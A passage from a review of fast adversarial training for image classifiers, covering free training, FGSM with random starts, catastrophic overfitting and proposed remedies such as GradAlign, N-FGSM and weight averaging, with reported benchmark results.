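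Wang and colleagues also focused on images near the decision boundary, but concluded that these need less perturbation. They trained networks with PGD and picked out the images whose predicted class changed under an attack with a tenth of the perturbation budget. Reducing the perturbation of those images during training had almost no effect on final robustness, and a small perturbation improved clean accuracy. Reducing it for the other images greatly weakened the defence.

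Their method therefore trains on a tenth of the budget wherever that is enough to fool the network, and on the full budget elsewhere. The images near the boundary get something close to a clean loss, while the rest get an adversarial loss with no clean part. A second term makes two augmented copies of each image, attacks both, and asks that the prediction halfway between the attacked copies match the average prediction for the clean copies. (The mixing proportion actually varies at random.)

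| CIFAR-10 network | Training | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | PGD | 82.92% | 46.74% |
| ResNet-18 | Robust alignment | 83.69% | 47.94% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | PGD | 87.49% | 50.96% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Robust alignment | 87.54% | 51.76% |

Both measures rose, which rarely happens with the fixed-weight losses, but the gains were about one point or less. In the wider network, TRADES was still slightly more robust, at 51.88%. These results are still the most reliable of the three because they come from AutoAttack, repeated runs and comparisons with strong baselines.

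The two studies of boundary images measure different things, although they seem to disagree about which images the attack should focus on. Ye's group leaves the unselected images clean, while Wang's group attacks every image to some degree. Ye's group also relied on the weaker test, so its result is not good evidence against Wang's.

The weight can also vary from image to image. In *MMT-ARD*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) train a small image-and-text model to imitate two larger ones, an ordinary teacher on clean images and a robust teacher on attacked images. The weight of the adversarial term rises with the robust teacher's confidence relative to the ordinary teacher's. They report in the text that robust accuracy on ImageNet rose by 4.32 points for the main model, but their table shows a rise from 49.00% to 49.34% at a budget of 1/255 and a fall from 13.76% to 12.92% at 4/255. Clean accuracy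 rose by 1.64 points. For another model, based on ResNet-101, robust accuracy at 1/255 rose from 20.44% to 27.30%, so the benefit varies greatly between architectures.

All these methods still require a multi-step attack. GAT and NuAT avoid most of that computation by using a single-step attack. Much like logit pairing and TRADES, they combine a clean loss with a penalty on the difference between clean and attacked outputs.

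## 2019–2020: The return of single-step training and its sudden collapse

PGD training had held up in the stronger tests of 2018, but few groups had enough computing power to use it on large images. Training a wide CIFAR-10 network against a seven-step attack took about four days on one GPU. For ImageNet, Kannan's group had used 53 GPUs, and another project had used 128. Two methods from 2019 and 2020 went back to computing a single input gradient per weight update. Both trained only on adversarial examples, with no clean loss.

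### Free adversarial training

A backward pass that computes the weight gradient can continue through the first layer to the pixels, which gives the input gradient at almost no extra cost. FGSM and PGD training run separate passes for the two. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, used one pass for both:

1. Add the current perturbation δ to a batch of images. At the start of training, δ is zero.
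2. Run one forward and one backward pass, and keep both gradients.
3. Move the weights against the weight gradient.
4. Add ε times the sign of the input gradient to δ, and clip δ to the budget.
5. Repeat these steps on the same batch until it has had m updates, then carry δ over to the next batch.

The repeats are necessary because the perturbation from one pass is ready only for the next. Over m repeats, each image gets several attack steps, although each step uses weights that are one update out of date. To keep the total computation constant, the method goes through the dataset m times less often. The network then gets as many weight updates as in ordinary training, and in about the same time. These are the results for a wide network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255:

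| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.45% | 33.92% | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.83% | 41.15% | 800 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.94% | 46.31% | 785 |
| PGD-7 | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 |

With m = 8, free training matched PGD training in a seventh of the time. On ImageNet at ε = 2/255, free training brought a ResNet-50 to 43.4% accuracy under a 50-step attack in less than 50 hours on four GPUs. At ε = 4/255, two-step PGD training reached higher accuracy than free training (36.4% versus 31.9%) but took about 3.5 times as long.

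### FGSM with a random start

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better Than Free*, asked why free training resists PGD when FGSM training does not, since both move every pixel by a full ε along the sign of the gradient. They focused on the starting point. Free training starts each step from an earlier perturbation, and on a new batch that perturbation was made for other images, so it is little better than noise. They therefore tried actual noise. Later papers call the resulting method FGSM-RS:

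1. Draw a starting perturbation δ₀, with each entry spread evenly between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the input gradient at x + δ₀.
3. Take one step of size η along its sign and clip the result to the budget:

$$\delta = \mathrm{clip}_{\varepsilon}\big(\delta_0 + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x + \delta_0, y))\big)$$

4. Update the weights on x + δ alone.

The best step size was about 1.25ε. Each update takes two pairs of forward and backward passes, as with plain FGSM, but adding a clean loss would now take a third pair.

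Tramèr's group had already trained a network on R+FGSM, in which the random start and the gradient step each move every pixel by exactly ε/2, but it did not resist PGD. Wong and colleagues tested both differences on MNIST at ε = 0.3, with ten runs each:

| Random start | Gradient step | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ±ε/2 | ε/2 | 34.6% ± 36.1 |
| ±ε/2 | ε | 26.5% ± 32.5 |
| Uniform | ε/2 | 72.9% ± 10.4 |
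| Uniform | ε | 86.2% ± 0.8 |

The spread in the first two rows is larger than the average, so some runs must have worked well while others failed.

Because single-step training had so often produced masked gradients, the group also ran an exact check that uses no gradients. They trained two small MNIST networks at ε = 0.3, one with PGD and one with FGSM-RS, and used integer programming to find the share of test images that no perturbation of up to 0.1 could make the network misclassify. It was 96.7% for the PGD network and 96.8% for the FGSM-RS network. The calculation was too large to run at ε = 0.3 or on networks trained on other datasets.

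On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, six minutes of FGSM-RS training gave 45% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts. On ImageNet at 2/255, 12 hours of training gave 43%. Free training had needed about 10 hours on CIFAR-10 and about 50 hours on ImageNet to reach the same accuracy levels.

### The attack and the schedule

Most of that speed came not from the attack but from two techniques that Wong and colleagues borrowed from DAWNBench, a contest for training networks quickly. One is a cyclic learning rate, which rises steadily from zero to a high peak and falls back to zero, so that training needs tens of epochs (passes through the data) instead of hundreds. The other is half-precision arithmetic, which newer GPUs run much faster. They applied both to all three training methods and measured the time to 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. In free training, each repeat of a batch counts towards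 the number of epochs.

| Training | Epochs | Seconds per epoch | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7, original code | 205 | 1,456 | 4,966 |
| Free, original code | 205 | 198 | 674 |
| PGD-7, fast schedule | 10 | 105 | 17.5 |
| Free, fast schedule | 80 | 13 | 17.4 |
| FGSM-RS, fast schedule | 15 | 25 | 6.3 |

PGD training became 284 times faster with no change to the attack, partly because the fast runs used a smaller network. Replacing PGD with FGSM-RS made training another 2.8 times faster. An FGSM-RS epoch takes about a quarter of the time of a PGD-7 epoch, as expected, since it uses two passes instead of eight, but FGSM-RS training needed 1.5 times as many epochs. Free training was no longer faster than PGD, because it still needed 80 epochs.

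Whether FGSM-RS is as effective as PGD training also depends on which PGD result it is compared with. Its best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, 46.06%, is about the same as the 45.80% that Mądry's group had published for PGD-7. But when Wong and colleagues trained their own network with PGD-7 on a fast schedule of 40 epochs, it reached 50.69%, 4.6 points higher than FGSM-RS. That training took 69 minutes, compared with 12 for FGSM-RS.

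On ImageNet, half precision alone would have cut free training's time from 52 hours to 39. FGSM-RS also trained on small images first and full-size ones last. With the same schedule and computation, free training reached 27.8% robust accuracy at 4/255, compared with 30.2% for FGSM-RS, but the group had not tuned the schedule for free training. With its own longer schedule, free training reached 31.1%, and its clean accuracy was five points higher than FGSM-RS's.

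### Catastrophic overfitting

Small changes to the recipe made it fail completely. Starting from the clean image gave 0.00% accuracy under PGD, and so did taking a step of 2ε from a random start. In these runs the network first became fairly robust. Then, within a couple of epochs, its accuracy under PGD fell to zero on both training and test images, while its accuracy under FGSM rose. Wong and colleagues called this catastrophic overfitting. The CIFAR-10 networks that Mądry's group trained with FGSM look as if they had collapsed in the same way.

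*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) describes one such run, which used plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Until about epoch 23 of 30, the average loss under PGD was at most 5% above the loss under FGSM, so a single step solved the inner maximisation almost perfectly. Then accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

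This sudden collapse differs from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images declines slowly during long adversarial training. With robust overfitting, the network stays robust on its training images. Robust overfitting also affects PGD training.

Because the collapse is so abrupt, it is easy to detect. Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on a single batch of training images after each epoch and stopped training if the accuracy suddenly fell. This rescued the failed variants in part:

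| Variant | Clean | PGD | Clean, stopped early | PGD, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start at the clean image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| Random start, step of 2ε | 86.05% | 0.00% | 70.93% | 40.38% |

Clean accuracy was about 15 points lower, probably in large part because training stopped roughly two-thirds of the way through the schedule, when the learning rate was still high.

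Checking once per epoch can also miss short collapses. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, Li, Jana and colleagues (2020) tested an FGSM-RS network every ten batches and found that even a successful run suddenly lost its robustness and regained it within a few batches. When they trained for 100 epochs with a learning rate that dropped in stages, all 25 runs collapsed permanently before epoch 70.

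### What the random start changes

Wong and colleagues thought the random start worked by adding variety. Plain FGSM changes each pixel by exactly ε up or down, so a network might learn to be robust only to changes of that size. In collapsed networks, more of the perturbations found by PGD did have values between −ε and ε.

Free training suggests that intermediate perturbation values are not necessary for robustness. Its perturbation starts at zero and moves in steps of ε, so each pixel's change is always −ε, 0 or ε, and the network still resists PGD attacks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion confirmed this directly by training with a ten-step attack but pushing every pixel's final change out to −ε or ε. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training.

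They proposed that the random start helps by making the perturbation shorter. Clipping cuts off part of the step for some pixels, and others start on the wrong side and don't reach the edge of the budget. With a step of 1.25ε, about 62% of the pixels end at the edge and the rest end somewhere between ε/4 and ε. For an image with n pixel values, they proved that the average squared length is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|_2^2 = n\Big(-\frac{\eta^3}{6\varepsilon} + \frac{\eta^2}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}\Big)$$

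The error of a linear approximation grows roughly with the square of this length, so FGSM should work better with shorter perturbations. The CIFAR-10 accuracies from Wong and colleagues show a clear pattern when compared with the formula. Sizes are in brightness levels, the budget is 8, and the third column gives the root-mean-square change per pixel value.

| Starting point | Step | Typical change | PGD accuracy |
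|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 8 | 8.0 | 0.00% |
| Previous batch's perturbation | 8 | 6.5 | 42.37% |
| Uniform noise | 8 | 6.5 | 44.01% |
| Uniform noise | 10 | 7.1 | 46.06% |
| Uniform noise | 16 | 8.0 | 0.00% |

The figure for the previous batch's perturbation assumes that gradient signs are unrelated from one batch to the next, which leaves about a third of the pixels unchanged. Training failed only in the two cases where the perturbation had its full length.

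If the length of the perturbation is what matters, plain FGSM with a smaller step should work as well as FGSM with a random start (FGSM-RS). Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained with a step of 7/255 and no random start, and tested at 8/255. Accuracy was 45.35%, compared with 45.60% for FGSM-RS and 36.35% for plain FGSM with the full step, all with early stopping.

Perturbation length can't be the whole explanation, however. On MNIST, R+FGSM perturbations are typically 0.71ε per pixel, compared with 0.82ε for a uniform start with a full step, yet R+FGSM gave far worse results. De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues later prevented the collapse in *Make Some Noise* (2022) by using noise of up to 2ε without clipping, which makes the perturbations longer than those of FGSM-RS.

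The benefit of the random start was limited. On CIFAR-10, it raised the largest budget at which single-step training worked from 6/255 to 9/255. At 10/255, accuracy under PGD was again 0%.

### Gradient alignment

FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly if the input gradient is the same everywhere within the budget. (Constant signs would be enough.) Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how close a network comes to this by comparing the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point nearby:

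$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x + u, y)\big)\Big]$$

where each entry of u is spread evenly between −ε and ε. They called this quantity gradient alignment. It is 1 if the two gradients always point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In the run that collapsed at epoch 23, it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch. The FGSM and PGD perturbations stopped pointing in similar directions at the same time.

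*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) tracked a collapse batch by batch and found that alignment began to fall about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. This timing suggests that the loss of alignment is more than a side effect of the collapse.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced the collapse in a network as small as one convolutional layer with four 3 × 3 filters, followed by ReLU units and a linear output. They trained it with FGSM on CIFAR-10 at 10/255, and it collapsed around epoch 6. By then one filter had become a Laplace filter, an edge detector that subtracts each pixel's surroundings from the pixel itself and so greatly amplifies fine noise. This filter and its outgoing weights kept growing, unlike the other filters and their weights. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, about its level before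 the collapse.

One filter can do this because of its ReLU units. On a clean image, the Laplace filter's output is negative at most positions, so most of its units are off and contribute nothing to the gradient. A little noise turns nearly half of them on. If all the outgoing weights have the same size, the alignment for a single filter is the number of units that are on in both images, divided by the geometric mean of the numbers on in each. For example, if 4 of 100 units are on for the clean image and 50 for the noisy one, with 2 in common, the alignment is 2/√(4 × 50), or about 0.14. The gradient at the clean image therefore gives FGSM very little information about the loss a short distance away.

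Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that a single-layer network with random weights and many filters has a gradient alignment of at least 0.5, and they measured 0.85 in an untrained ResNet-18. This high initial alignment explains why FGSM training works at first. They could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks, so their detailed explanation of it comes only from the small network.

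### GradAlign

Their remedy was to keep the gradients aligned during training. GradAlign adds a penalty to the FGSM loss:

$$L(\theta, x + \delta_{\text{FGSM}}, y) + \lambda\Big(1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta, x + u, y)\big)\Big)$$

GradAlign's penalty depends only on the directions of the gradients, while the penalty implicit in the 2014 mixed loss depends on their size. Explicitly penalizing gradient size was less reliable than GradAlign. When added to FGSM training with perturbations of size 16/255, it gave 13.64% accuracy under PGD, with a large spread between runs, compared with 28.88% for GradAlign.

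Like other explicit gradient penalties, GradAlign needs second derivatives, which make training about three times slower than with plain FGSM. The penalty weight λ also has to grow with the perturbation budget, from 0.2 at 8/255 to 2 at 16/255 on CIFAR-10, and the collapse returns if λ is too small.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each method at budgets from 1/255 to 16/255, and tested it at the same budget with 50 PGD steps and ten restarts. Up to 6/255, all the methods did about equally well. These are averages over five runs at two larger budgets, without early stopping:

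| Training | Clean, 8/255 | PGD, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | PGD, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.16% | 0.02% | 73.76% | 0.00% |
| FGSM-RS | 84.32% | 45.10% | 72.18% | 0.00% |
| Free, m = 8 | 77.92% | 45.90% | 48.10% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 81.00% | 47.58% | 58.46% | 28.88% |
| PGD-2 | 82.15% | 48.43% | 68.65% | 9.92% |
| PGD-10 | 81.88% | 50.04% | 60.28% | 33.24% |

GradAlign was the only single-step method that did not collapse at 16/255. Even two-step training collapsed there in some runs, so the failure is not limited to single-step attacks. On SVHN, the collapse occurred at smaller perturbations. At 8/255, FGSM-RS had 0.00% accuracy under PGD, compared with 42.08% for GradAlign and 52.08% for PGD-10.

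The gains look smaller under AutoAttack. At 8/255, GradAlign kept 44.54% accuracy and FGSM-RS 42.80%. At 16/255, GradAlign kept 20.56%, eight points less than under PGD.

GradAlign's extra computation is also hard to justify at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. Training with PGD-2 takes three forward and backward passes per update, about half the computation of GradAlign, and produced slightly more robust models. In the 2026 tests by Pan and Yao, GradAlign took 80% of the time of PGD training with weight averaging, and its models were 2.5 points less robust under AutoAttack. GradAlign's main contribution was to show that keeping the loss nearly linear is enough to prevent the collapse.

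Results on ImageNet differed from those on the smaller datasets. Plain FGSM did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255, and reached 42.1% and 30.6% accuracy under PGD, compared with 41.1% and 27.8% for FGSM with a random start (FGSM-RS). The random start therefore probably contributed little to the 43% that Wong and colleagues reported on ImageNet. At 6/255, FGSM-RS collapsed after about three epochs and ended at 0.1%, while plain FGSM reached 20.6%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion lacked the resources to repeat these runs with different random seeds, so the reversal may be due to chance.

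## 2020–2026: Explanations of the collapse and ways to prevent it

GradAlign showed that keeping the gradients aligned keeps FGSM training robust, but not why they lose their alignment. Since 2020, researchers have looked for the cause in the fixed size of the perturbation, the training images, the shape of the loss and the path of the weights during training.

### A step of fixed length

Kim, Lee and Lee argued in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) that FGSM perturbs each image by only one distance, so a network can have a low training loss at that distance and still misclassify points closer to the image. They called this decision boundary distortion. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) describes the network as appearing robust to the largest perturbation but being vulnerable to smaller ones.

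Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, tested FGSM perturbations shortened to 20% and 60% of their original length. Shorter perturbations are weaker against a robust network, but after the collapse, the shortened perturbations fooled the network more often than the full-length ones.

Kim's group therefore computed one gradient, tested several points along the perturbation with forward passes, and trained on the nearest point that the network misclassified. De Jorge and colleagues tuned this method for each dataset and budget, but training still collapsed in some settings. One possible reason is that the method searches only along the FGSM direction. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's plots show that in some batches during the collapse, no perturbation in that direction worked, whatever its length.

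De Jorge's group changed the noise instead. In FGSM-RS, the noise and the gradient step share one budget, so clipping removes more of the step as the noise grows. Their method, N-FGSM, treats the noise as data augmentation and leaves the attack its full length:

1. Add noise to every pixel, spread evenly between −2ε and 2ε.
2. Compute the input gradient at the noisy image.
3. Move every pixel by ε along the gradient's sign, without clipping the result to the budget around the clean image.
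4. Update the weights on this image.

If the noise is unrelated to the gradient's sign, the typical change per pixel is √(4/3 + 1) × ε, or about 12 brightness levels at ε = 8, compared with 7.1 for FGSM-RS. The size of the gradient step relative to the noise seems to matter more than the total change. With noise of up to ε, a step of 1.25ε gave 49.68% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, while a step of 1.5ε gave zero.

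N-FGSM takes a third of GradAlign's computation and matched or beat its robustness, although it required more noise or a smaller step at a few of the largest budgets. On ImageNet at a budget of 6/255, it reached 17.12% accuracy under PGD, compared with 16.49% for FGSM-RS and 0.08% for plain FGSM. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had earlier found the opposite at that budget: FGSM-RS collapsed and plain FGSM did not. Which method fails on ImageNet evidently depends on the training setup or chance.

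Teymourian and colleagues tested a collapsed network, trained at 8/255, with FGSM steps of many sizes, both along and against the gradient. Along the gradient, accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but was high again at 6/255. Against the gradient, it was high at 2/255 and dropped at 6/255. They call this epsilon overfitting and attribute it to perturbations that vary too little in size and direction.

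Their method, SORA, estimates how far the attack should go before the loss starts to fall. Let g be the gradient where the step begins, p its sign, and g′ the gradient after a step of α₀. The best step is then

$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha_0}{1 - \dfrac{p \cdot g'}{\|g\|_1}}$$

The fraction is the slope of the loss along the attack direction after the step, divided by the slope before it. If the slope keeps changing at the same rate, it reaches zero at α*. In the earlier one-pixel example, where the loss was 4δ(1 − δ), the slope falls from 4 to 2 after a step of 0.25. The formula gives 0.25/(1 − 0.5) = 0.5, which is where the loss peaks.

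The backward pass that updates the weights already provides g′, so the estimate takes almost no extra computation. SORA averages the fraction over past batches, applies the result to the next batch, and caps α* at 2ε. It then draws each pixel's step at random between zero and α*.

On CIFAR-10, SORA used the maximum step almost throughout, so the curvature estimate had hardly any effect. The estimate mattered on PathMNIST, a set of small medical images of tissue, where SORA kept 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 1.90% for N-FGSM. In a separate ablation, removing the estimated step size reduced accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.56% to 17.23%, while removing the random variation between pixels reduced it only to 45.35%. Choosing the right average step therefore mattered far more than varying the step between pixels. This fits poorly with explaining the collapse by a lack of variety,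 although the random start still supplied some variety in every version.

### The images that fail first

The best step size may also differ between images. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) divided the CIFAR-10 training images by the size of their input gradients and ran FGSM-RS on each subset. As the step size increased, training collapsed first on the subsets with large gradients. The paper's method therefore gives such images smaller steps.

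Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, sorted each batch by the network's confidence in the true class and raised the perturbation budget from 8/255 to 16/255 for a quarter of the batch at a time. Training collapsed when the quarter with the lowest confidence got the larger budget, but not when the quarter with the highest confidence did.

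These are probably mostly the same images, because the input gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks as the probability of the correct class approaches one. Images that the network classifies with low confidence therefore tend to have larger gradients.

When the group divided the batch into 32 parts and reduced the budget of the least confident part to 4/255, clean accuracy rose by 1.06 points and accuracy under PGD by 0.47. Their full method uses budgets from 4/255 for the least confident images to 12/255 for the most confident. It also changes the labels of misclassified images to put more weight on the true class and less on the strongest wrong one.

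### Features in the data and in the perturbation

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues changed the data and kept the attack the same. In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022), they asked whether a network collapses because this lets it avoid learning complex robust features. They added a simple pattern v(y), determined by the image's class y, to each image:

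$$\tilde{x} = x + \beta\, v(y)$$

The scale β controls how useful and how robust the pattern is. A network can classify from the pattern alone if β is large enough, while a weaker pattern may be useful but easy for an attacker to erase. FGSM training collapsed at smaller budgets on images with these patterns added than on the original images.

This is stronger evidence of a cause than most measurements in this field, because the experimenters controlled the feature and the collapse followed. It shows that easy features can trigger the collapse, but not that they are responsible for it when training on unmodified photographs, because the corresponding features there are much harder to identify.

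He, Li and colleagues suggested another possible explanation in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2023), which is that the network learns from the perturbation itself. They called this self-fitting. On this account, an FGSM perturbation carries information about the network that made it, and the network learns to use that information through a separate pathway. Self-fitting resembles label leaking, but it does not require the perturbation to encode the true label in a fixed way.

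In *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization* (2023), Lin, Yu and Liu added a penalty to suppress abnormal adversarial examples, whose loss is lower after the attack than before it. Training on these examples, which the attack has made easier to classify, can distort the loss further. However, Teymourian's group found that the share of abnormal examples began to rise only after the gradients had started to lose their alignment, so the examples are more likely to speed up the collapse than to start it. On PathMNIST, training with the penalty left only 1.89% accuracy under AutoAttack.

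*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the collapse to the effect of a backdoor attack, in which someone plants a pattern in the training data so that the network gives a chosen answer whenever it sees that pattern. The closer comparison is with "unlearnable" data, where every training image carries a small perturbation and keeps its correct label. A network trained on such data learns the perturbations and does badly on clean images.

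The group tested whether FGSM perturbations contain a common pattern for each class, which could serve as a trigger. They kept a running average of the perturbation signs for each class and added a penalty on perturbations close to that average. These are the final results for FGSM-RS on CIFAR-10 at 16/255:

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD-50 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 80.80% | 76.62% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
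| With the penalty | 73.34% | 44.15% | 21.00% | 14.76% |

The penalty prevented the collapse, but other results fit the trigger explanation less well. The distributions of perturbations for different classes were distinct in the stable network but overlapped completely in the collapsed one, where one would expect them to separate if the perturbations had become clear signals of the class. The group replies that the shared pattern makes up only a small part of each perturbation. Separately, the printed penalty compares gradient signs, which don't respond to small changes in the weights, so gradient descent could act on it only through some smoother substitute.

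The analogy led to a remedy that works on both problems. Collapsed networks had a few convolutional weights far larger than the average in their layer, so the group penalised such outliers. At 16/255, the penalty raised FGSM-RS's final accuracy under AutoAttack from zero to 15.70%. Ordinary L2 regularisation did not prevent the collapse. For networks trained on unlearnable images, the same penalty raised clean accuracy from 17.50% to 86.71% when the added perturbations were at most 4/255, but only from 9.85% to 46.57% at 8/255.

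Fine-tuning a collapsed network on clean images for one epoch, a standard defense against backdoors, also restored stable training for a while, but the group warns that the collapse tends to return.

### The shape of the loss

Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues avoided GradAlign's slow second derivatives in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting* (2024). Their method, ELLE, picks two random points xₐ and x_b within the budget and a third point between them, x_c = (1 − t)xₐ + t x_b, where t is a random number between 0 and 1. It then penalises

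$$\Big(L(\theta, x_c, y) - (1-t)\,L(\theta, x_a, y) - t\,L(\theta, x_b, y)\Big)^2$$

If the loss is linear, its value at x_c is the weighted average of its values at the other two points, and the penalty is zero. For example, if the loss is 1 and 3 at the two ends and 2.6 halfway between them, the penalty is (2.6 − 2)² = 0.36. Computing the penalty takes three extra forward passes and an ordinary backward pass.

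The penalty measures curvature between random points, which may not lie where the attack moves the input. When Teymourian's group tracked training batch by batch, the penalty reacted to the collapse later than gradient alignment did. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, ELLE's AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 averaged 32.46% with a standard deviation of 25.27 points, so at least one run must have collapsed.

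A different geometric explanation starts from the choice of norm. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, observed that training collapsed under an L∞ budget of 8/255 but not under an L2 budget of 32/255. The comparison is uneven, because the L∞ perturbation has an L2 length of up to 1.74 on CIFAR-10, about 14 times the L2 budget. They then studied the norms in between, for which the best single step is

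$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)\left(\frac{|g|}{\|g\|_q}\right)^{q-1}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

with the power applied to each pixel separately. At p = 2 this is the rescaled gradient, and as p grows it approaches FGSM. For large p, only pixels with very small gradients move much less than ε. In fixed-norm training on CIFAR-10, values such as 2 and 4 were stable but gave only 20–40% accuracy under PGD, while values of 32 and above eventually led to a collapse.

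They proposed that the danger comes from taking a full L∞ step when a few pixels dominate the gradient. To measure this, they adapted the participation ratio, which physicists use to describe how widely an electron is spread out:

$$\mathrm{PR}_1 = \left(\frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}\right)^2$$

The ratio PR₁ is roughly the number of pixels that contribute to the gradient. It equals the number of inputs d if all gradient entries have the same size, and 1 if only one is nonzero. The cosine of the angle between the FGSM perturbation and the gradient is √(PR₁/d). For the earlier two-pixel gradient (3, −0.1), PR₁ is 1.07 and the cosine is 0.73. FGSM moves both pixels by the same amount, although changing the second has much less effect on the loss.

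The participation ratio fell sharply when FGSM training collapsed. To prevent the collapse, Mehouachi and Jabari choose the norm's order p for each image, using a lower value when the gradient is more concentrated. This adds about 2% overhead to FGSM training and avoided the collapse over 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, with a perturbation size of 6/255, the method reached 19.79% accuracy under PGD. Its best AutoAttack result on CIFAR-10, 49.62%, also used a noisy start and a consistency term, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the norm.

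Lowering p changes both the perturbation's length and its direction. On CIFAR-10 with p = 32, the typical change per pixel is at most 0.78ε, which is smaller than in FGSM-RS. Plain FGSM with a smaller step also avoids the collapse at moderate budgets, so part of the benefit of lowering p could come from weaker perturbations. Training on perturbations with the same direction, rescaled to FGSM's length, would show how much of the benefit comes from the reduced length.

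### The path of the weights

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, examined how the weights themselves move. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255 and saved two versions every 100 batches. One was the current weights w. The other was their moving average w̄, which changes after every update by

$$\bar{w} \leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar{w} + 0.0005\,w$$

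so it mostly reflects the last few thousand updates. Pan recomputed the batch normalisation statistics before each test, since the averaged network otherwise performs no better than guessing. These are the results on either side of the collapse:

| Measure | Before | 100 batches later | Averaged weights, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% | not reported |
| PGD-10 accuracy | 44% | 11% | 44–46% |
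| Cosine between the training attack and PGD | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.75–0.83 |

Pan then interpolated linearly from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the training attack at each point. For checkpoints after the collapse, the network lost 69–77% of its PGD-10 accuracy along this line, mostly in roughly the last third. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% and was no lower at the collapsed weights. He concludes that the loss does almost nothing to prevent this movement, so random variation between batches can carry the weights out of the robust region.

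The 7.5% may be larger than it sounds. The training protocol uses label smoothing of 0.4, which spreads 40% of the target probability evenly over the ten classes. If the measured loss includes this smoothing, its lowest possible value is about 1.44, while uniform guessing gives 2.30. For a loss halfway between them, 7.5% is a sixth of the range. The result still shows no high barrier between the robust and collapsed weights, but it is weaker evidence that their training losses are nearly the same.

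Pan measured at finer intervals and found that the training attack and PGD began to point in different directions 200–300 batches before robustness fell. Accuracy under a PGD attack with only three steps of 2/255 rose to 86%, so this attack did not reveal the collapse. The order in which images failed was partly predictable. Those that failed early had a median logit margin of 1.02 before the collapse, compared with 1.62 for the rest, and the order was similar in a second training run (rank correlation 0.48). This agrees with the experiments on low-confidence images and suggests that a collapse that looks simultaneous when measured once per epoch spreads from the images with the smallest margins to the others.

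### Resetting to the average

Because the averaged weights stayed robust while the current ones collapsed, Pan used them as a backup:

1. After each epoch, measure the current network's PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 held-out images.
2. If it is more than 8 points below its best value so far, replace the weights with their moving average.
3. Wait at least three epochs before another reset, and stop after five.

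In healthy runs, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while the first bad epoch of each observed collapse brought a drop of at least 9.6 points. In one run, a reset threshold of 8 points led to 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack. Raising the threshold to 10 delayed the reset by one epoch, by which time the average had already deteriorated, and the run ended at 7.94%.

Pan applied the rule to a method that trains on a clean loss plus penalties for differences between clean and attacked outputs. Two of four runs on CIFAR-10 collapsed without resets, but none collapsed with them, and the four runs with resets available averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. Only one of those four needed any resets; the text reports three and a table reports four. Resetting the same run at a fixed epoch, with no monitoring, worked almost as well, so the benefit came from the averaged weights.

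The rule fails in plain FGSM training, where Pan made his main measurements. Training with the rule ended at 38.34%, about the same as keeping the averaged network. He explains that the weights drift persistently in one direction, so the average eventually follows them. The penalties in his own method are meant to prevent that.

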